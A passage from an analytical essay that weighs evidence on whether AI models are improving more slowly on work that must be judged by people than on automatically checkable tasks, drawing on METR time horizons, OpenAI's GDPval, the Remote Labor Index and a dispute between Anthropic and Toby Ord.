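On that reading, a chart of the number of useful designs would stay at zero, while a chart of the graders' descriptions would rise by at least one category in a year. Similarly, when 12 OpenAI models tried to reproduce the debate experiment, the number of requirements met rose long before any model reliably passed.

However, nobody can convert "clearly below" and "borderline above" into a doubling time, so these results don't show whether evaluation design is improving more slowly than programming. The philosophy result compares models with people and, as reported, includes no earlier score, so it is evidence of how good the models are but not how fast they are improving. There are also few judgment tasks. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

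The pace on checkable tasks is uncertain too, because most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. ErnestScribbler found that most errors in the human times would barely change METR's doubling time, but couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too short, and progress on checkable tasks would be faster than METR's chart shows.

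### Comparisons with professionals' work

Blind comparisons with human professionals should show whether judged work is barely improving. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and the deliverables include legal briefs, slide presentations and nursing care plans. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. OpenAI reports the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties on 220 of the tasks.

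| Model | Release | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |

The odds of a win or tie rose about 4.5-fold in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, then nearly eightfold in the next seven months, so improvement in this graded work was fast and sped up. Unlike on Arena, where changing opponents could account for a rise, here the professionals' work stays the same.

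Experts agreed with each other on 71% of the comparisons, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them on 66%. If each expert's verdict is either right or wrong, and experts make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A model that deserved to win every comparison would then score only about 82%. Real graders probably make fewer mistakes when one answer is much better, so the highest achievable score is probably above 82%. Still, GPT-5.4 may have been near the point where further improvement would no longer raise its score on this test.

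The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version in which a language model compares answers from two AI models, and turns the results into Elo ratings. This version is cheaper to repeat, but it drops the expert graders and the direct comparison with a professional's work.

GDPval's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The model gets the instructions and the files it needs, makes one attempt and never has to deal with a client who changes the brief. OpenAI created the test and trained the models in the table, so it may have trained them on similar tasks. Any resulting improvement at those tasks would be real, but it might not extend to judged work in general.

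Performance is much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. It has 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and video games, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. At launch, the best AI agent tested succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%.

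At that level, the acceptance rate can barely distinguish one model from the next. An agent that completed four projects and one that completed six might easily swap ranks on a different set of projects. The evaluators therefore also compared agents' work in pairs, and newer agents did steadily better on that measure, although nearly all of their projects still failed. The launch results show that the agents of 2025 were far from doing whole freelance projects, but the acceptance rate alone would have made their progress look almost flat.

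### The dispute between Anthropic and Toby Ord

In June 2026, Anthropic and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord disagreed about this evidence. Anthropic said that every capability it can measure had so far followed the same curve, including ones that feel "squishier", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Ord, who also wrote the analysis of reinforcement learning's inefficiency, said that capabilities that are hard to verify follow a lower curve.

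Anthropic's best figure comes from its employees' use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, about a ninefold increase in the odds of success. These tasks had no clear specification, and the engineer didn't know in advance what the answer would look like. In one, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours.

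Another Claude model judged a session successful if Claude Code had clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. If Anthropic changed that judge during the six months, part of the rise could come from the change. The set of tasks was not fixed either, and Anthropic warns that changes in employees' workloads can cause short-term fluctuations. More independent evidence comes from employees' behavior. For a year, they have corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less and less often, including on the most open-ended tasks. However, they may be checking its work less because they trust it more.

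Many open-ended engineering problems are also easy to check at the end. Finding the setting that crashes a training job is hard, but once someone changes it, the job either runs or crashes. Success on such problems shows that models can cope with vague instructions, but it reveals less about work where nobody can tell for certain whether the result is good.

#### Choosing the next step in research

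Anthropic's other test is closer to pure judgment. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 13-point gain has a standard error of about 6 points. That makes it barely statistically significant, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 25 points. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because both models were tested on the same moments.

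Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so Opus 4.5's 51% win rate does not mean that it had matched their judgment. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This shows that the judge didn't simply favour Claude over people, but it may still have preferred the newest Claude's way of writing to an older one's, which would distort the trend.

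#### What they disagree about

Both sides accept that models are worse at judgment, but they disagree about the trend in judgment. Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, and that people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. Its less conservative view is that such "research taste" may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

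The data behind "the same curve" can't show whether judged work is improving more slowly, because the measures have no common unit. On a computer-scored test of making training code run faster, Claude's average speedup went from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Nobody can tell whether this is more or less progress than moving from 51% to 64% in choosing research steps. All of Anthropic's measures were rising, which is evidence against a general plateau in judged work, but judged work could still be improving at a slower rate.

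Anthropic's claim also covers only the capabilities it can measure. The hardest ones to measure are the most likely to be missing from its charts, so the charts might not show it if those capabilities are improving more slowly.

### Looking for the features that make tasks hard

A more direct approach is to look for what the tasks that AI finds unexpectedly hard have in common. An independent analyst tried this with METR's time-horizon tasks. GPT-5.4 entered each task's computer environment and answered about 25 yes/no questions about it, such as whether a model could cheaply check its own score, whether the task resembled common training tasks, and whether it needed a new idea. For each task, the analyst then calculated

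$$\text{residual} = \text{actual success rate} - \text{success rate predicted from the task's length}$$

and averaged this over four models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A negative residual means that the task was harder for AI than its length for a person would suggest. If easy checking is what helps models, tasks whose scores they can check cheaply should tend to have positive residuals.

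The analysis found almost no clear effects. The three features the analyst had preregistered as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to the one expected. Only one of the other features had a significant effect in the expected direction. Models did somewhat better on tasks they could solve by combining known approaches, but this result was barely significant, and only on one of the three statistics used.

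This is weak evidence against the training explanation, because METR's time-horizon tasks are all automatically scored, so comparing them can reveal little about the effect of verifiability. A model may check its own work more easily on some tasks than on others, but none of them depends on whether an expert finds the result thoughtful or useful. The yes/no answers also came from a language model, with limited human checking, and mistakes in them would hide real relationships. The analyst still suspects that models do best on work that resembles their training and on work that they can improve in small steps while watching a score.

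### A lower level or a slower slope

Suppose AI has a time horizon of 16 hours on checkable tasks, doubling every four months, and 1 hour on judged tasks. The judged horizon might be growing at the same pace or, say, at half the pace:

| | Checkable tasks | Judged tasks, same pace | Judged tasks, half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon now | 16 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Horizon in 16 months | 256 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |
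| Delay behind checkable tasks now | – | 16 months | 16 months |
| Delay in 16 months | – | 16 months | 24 months |

If AI improves as fast on judged work as on checkable tasks, it will stay 16 months behind on judged work, and its performance there can be predicted from its performance on checkable tasks 16 months earlier. If it improves half as fast on judged work, the delay will keep growing. Today's horizons are the same in both cases, so a single comparison can't distinguish them, however large the gap.

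In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the gap. He compared each company's internal time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time there, with a horizon extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

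A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is a delay of about 18 months. If the delay stayed constant, the gap would be compatible with equally fast progress on both kinds of work.

Naam argues that the gap is widening instead. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than predicted by extrapolations of METR's chart or by the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress. This is evidence of slower improvement, but four months is a short period, and employees may give better models harder jobs, which would hold the internal horizon down. Naam also compared the internal data with extrapolations, so the gap could widen because the extrapolations rose too fast. The comparison is also between messy work and tidy tests, not between judged and checkable work, and much of what OpenAI's employees ask for is probably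 code that a computer can test.

The evidence that AI performs worse on work that must be judged is stronger than the evidence that it is improving more slowly there. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, while the same generation of models was completing week-long tasks with checkable answers. Maintainers also rejected about half of the patches that had passed automated tests. Strict grading may explain part of these gaps, but a difference of 24 points remained after METR corrected for this in the maintainer study.

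Results on the rate of improvement are mixed. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual level. Scores on graded mathematical proofs rose from under 5% to full marks in 16 months, and GDPval scores rose faster after GPT-5 than before it. Proofs and GDPval tasks are also the kinds of judged work where experts can most easily say what a good answer contains, which makes them easier to train on. The training argument gives the most reason to expect slower improvement in work such as choosing research directions, but the evidence for it is thinnest there because few judged tests of such work have used the same tasks and graders across several model generations.
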